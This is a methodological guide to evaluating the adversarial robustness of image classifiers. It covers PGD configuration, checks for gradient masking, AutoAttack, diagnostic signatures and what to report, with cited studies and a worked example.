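The size of the loss is a poor guide to robustness. Durgule adversarially trained two Fashion-MNIST networks, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded PGD's path for each network on 3,000 images it classified correctly before the attack.

| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 86.02% | 84.43% |
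| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |

Under attack at 0.1, the two networks' loss curves were similar and ended at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that such curves don't measure robustness, and that the step at which each image first fails better distinguishes the networks.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the loss curves because they come from the smaller budget, where the two networks' robust accuracies were also similar. About 85% of the images the first network classified correctly stayed correct under attack, compared with about 89% for the second, so failure times can't have separated the networks very sharply either. The figures do show that results at one budget can reveal very little about results at a larger one.

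Durgule also measured how well the gradient's direction agreed from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average at the first step was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one, so low agreement does not prove gradient masking.

All of Durgule's networks had clean accuracies of at least 84%, so the study leaves open how these measurements behave in severely inaccurate models. Durgule warns that with few correctly classified images left, a smooth curve could reflect a degenerate model rather than a robust one.

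### More steps and more restarts

The researcher should increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. *Keep It Real* shows how much this can matter. It tested ImageNet classifiers that compress and rebuild each picture before labelling it. One compressor had a setting for how realistic the rebuilt pictures look. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, measured on 5,000 images.

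| Steps | Low realism (46.14% clean) | High realism (62.02% clean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The high-realism model seems to keep more than a third of its correct answers after ten attack steps, but after 400 it keeps about a tenth, and its accuracy is still falling. The study's main comparison used ten steps, so it overstated the robustness of these models. The low-realism model, which has less than 50% clean accuracy, also loses almost all its correct answers to a well-run attack.

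The steps must also add up to enough distance to cross the ball. The invented attack could move a pixel value by at most 10 × 0.5/255 = 5/255, less than its budget of 8/255. With 40 steps of 2/255, the model classifies only 1,150 of the 4,200 images correctly. Doubling the steps to 80 leaves 1,120 correct, and ten random restarts leave 1,050. The number has nearly stopped falling, so further runs of the same attack would probably not lower it much.

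Another useful check at this stage is which picture the program returns. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last picture even if an earlier one had fooled the model. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* demonstrates the effect on a network whose layers keep only their strongest outputs, which makes the loss very irregular. On five images, too few to measure how common the fault is, robust accuracy was 100% with Foolbox's PGD and 60% with a version that kept the best picture. Averaging the gradient over 300 nearby points at each step lowered it to 20%.

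### A budget that no classifier should survive

Raising the budget tests the attack more than the model. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because the attack can still use every smaller change. At an L∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to turn every picture the same grey, accuracy on balanced classes can't be above chance. At a budget of 1, accuracy should be zero unless the classifier always gives the same answer.

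The step size or number of steps has to grow with the perturbation budget, or accuracy may level off above zero only because the attack can't cross the larger ball.

The invented classifier labels 210 images correctly at a budget of 16/255 and none at 32/255, as it should.

*Keep It Real* argues that if a model fails at large budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be real. Such failure is reasonable but weak evidence, because adversarial images may be easy to find in a large ball and still hard to find near the edge of a small one, as Tjeng and colleagues saw on MNIST. The study also reports signs that masking became worse at its largest budget, so masking depends on the budget.

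### Random noise and attacks without gradients

PGD uses gradients, so it should do better than an attack that doesn't. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each image. If one of them fools the classifier on an image that PGD failed to break, PGD can be improved. The comparison has to be made image by image, because PGD can do better on average and still miss images that a weaker attack breaks.

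Gradient-free attacks use a smarter search than adding random noise. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates a useful direction in which to change the picture from the loss at pairs of nearby pictures. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture. These attacks can take more than 100,000 queries and tend to do badly against models that randomly change their input.

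The invented example shows little sign of masking. Noise fools the classifier on 5 of 100 sampled images, all of which PGD had already broken. A gradient-free attack breaks 2,700 of the 4,200 correctly classified images, and PGD had missed only six of those 2,700.

Researchers can also use noise to test the gradient itself. *Keep It Real* did this for a classifier with another compressor, Hyperprior. The classifier's clean accuracy was 79.20%, and PGD with 400 steps and a budget of 16/255 lowered it only to 77.84%. With random noise in place of the compressor's gradient, the attack lowered accuracy to 76.58%, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise.

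That result alone could also come from a very robust model, on which every attack fails, but other attacks ruled this out. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradient in place of the compressor's, which lowered accuracy to 0.02% at only 8/255. Even an attack that ignored the compressor lowered accuracy to 27.16%.

Friedewald and colleagues applied four tests for masking to their weak detector:

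- PGD with 20 times the largest budget must succeed.
- SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The loss must not fall as the budget grows.
- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random change.

The detector passed all four tests in each of 50 cases, but each case used only one example, and ten cases reused earlier attacks. The test for a falling loss was also certain to pass, because the researchers carried forward the best attack from every smaller budget. Without that step, the loss rose consistently in 35 of 40 separate cases. The accuracy is stronger evidence. Masking makes a model look more accurate than it is, but accuracy fell to 6.5% at the largest budget, so masking could have inflated that figure by at most 6.5 percentage points.

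### AutoAttack

The last check is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning by the user. It combines four attacks:

| Attack | What it does | Standard setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Looks for any wrong label | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | Pushes the picture towards one wrong class at a time | Nine classes, 100 steps each |
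| Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Looks for the nearest picture across the decision boundary | Nine classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random and keeps changes that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD halves its step size when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks for this after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It explores the ball with long steps early on, then refines the best result with shorter ones. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, so one unusual gradient doesn't completely change the direction.

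Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. They present it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

The targeted DLR loss uses the fourth-highest logit, so it can't be used on classifiers with fewer than four classes. The DLR loss can also fail when all the logits are nearly equal, because it divides by the difference between them. Pintor and colleagues saw this in a model that rejects suspicious images, where Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy. Underfit classifiers can also have similar logits, so it helps to check the result of each part separately.

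Running the attack once for every target class is slow. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) presents a version of Auto-PGD that needs only one run. It starts with the cross-entropy loss, then switches to the DLR loss. The strongest version adds a few steps between the two that push the picture away from a class to which the model assigns a low probability. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 model with 92.44% clean accuracy and a budget of 8/255.

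| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Untargeted, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Untargeted, combined | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The combined attack took a seventh as long as the targeted one and came within 0.15 percentage points of its result. Using the two losses in the opposite order was less effective, leaving accuracy at 69.55%. The combined attack's speed suits it to repeated tests during development, although Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried it only on models trained to be robust.

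After AutoAttack, the invented classifier still labels 980 images correctly, a robust accuracy of 9.8%. This is close to the 10.5% measured using PGD with the corrected settings. AutoAttack's conditional success rate is 77%. The original figure of 39% came from using the wrong labels and steps that were too short. The classifier is both underfit and easy to fool.

### Signatures of the five cases

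The table shows the usual pattern for each explanation. "Underfit" here means a weak model with no special robustness.

| Check | Robust | Underfit | Collapsed | Masked gradients | Wrongly configured attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | often below an ordinary model's | far below an ordinary model's, above chance | chance or lower | any | any |
| Predicted classes | all | most or all, often unevenly | one | usually all | usually all |
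| Conditional success rate | low | usually high | zero | low | low |
| Loss by step | rises a little, then levels off | rises, then levels off | flat | flat or jagged | still rising at the end, or flat |
| Images with zero gradient | few | few | all | sometimes many | few |
| More steps and restarts | little change | little change | no change | may help | often a large fall in accuracy |
| Very large budget | accuracy reaches zero | accuracy reaches zero | no change | accuracy may stay above zero | accuracy may stay above zero |
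| Noise and gradient-free attacks | find almost nothing new | find almost nothing new | find nothing | may find images PGD missed | may find images PGD missed |
| AutoAttack compared with PGD | slightly stronger | slightly stronger | no difference | often much stronger | often much stronger |

A model can match more than one column. The network with 27.07% clean accuracy that Tjeng and colleagues tested was both underfit and robust. If the invented classifier were like that network, nearly all of its 3,900 correct answers would have stayed correct under every check up to AutoAttack.

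Passing every check in the "robust" column doesn't prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare these checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has no bugs.

### How well the checks repair published results

Pintor and colleagues applied their six tests to seven published defences and repaired the faults they found in the attacks. They attacked 100 test images per model, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, two untargeted versions of Auto-PGD and the repaired attack.

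| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | gradients vanish | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Keeping only the strongest outputs | irregular loss | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random changes to the input | irregular loss | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Group of diverse networks | only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
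| Detector of altered images | tiny, unscaled gradients | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual images | unfinished attack | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

For four of the seven, at least one version of Auto-PGD brought accuracy within two percentage points of the repaired attack's result. For the other three, both versions left accuracy far too high, so an automatic attack can't replace inspecting how the model and the attack work together.

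The tests flagged neither an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy nor an adversarially trained one with 48%, but two models are too few to estimate how often the tests raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues also chose defences whose evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong. The results show that the tests can catch known faults, but are weaker evidence that they would catch faults nobody has yet described.

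### What to report

Readers can interpret a PGD result only if the researcher states:

- the clean accuracy, and the accuracy of an ordinary model on the same data;
- the conditional success rate and the robust accuracy;
- the number of images attacked, and how the researcher chose them;
- the epsilon budget, with its norm and pixel scale;
- the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts;
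- the loss, and whether the attack was targeted.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. They also say that a comparison with an earlier defence should use the lowest accuracy since found for that defence, not the figure in its original paper.

The precision of a robust accuracy estimate depends on the number of images tested. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per model, at several L∞ budgets. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

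An average can also hide images that are much easier to attack than the rest. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones they expected to lie close to the decision boundary. After adversarial training, they attacked the images whose wrong labels the network had learned. PGD restored the original label for 91.10% of them, while its success rate on ordinary images was 36.82%. These images are artificial, and the attack pushed them towards their real class, so the higher figure doesn't apply to normal test images. Reporting accuracy at several budgets reveals some of this variation.

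For the invented classifier, a complete statement could read:

> Clean accuracy was 42.0% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. We attacked all 4,200 correctly classified images with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. We ran untargeted PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 80 steps of 2/255 and ten random restarts. It caused the model to misclassify 3,150 of the images (75.0%), leaving a robust accuracy of 10.5%. AutoAttack with its standard settings caused 3,220 misclassifications (76.7%), leaving 9.8%.
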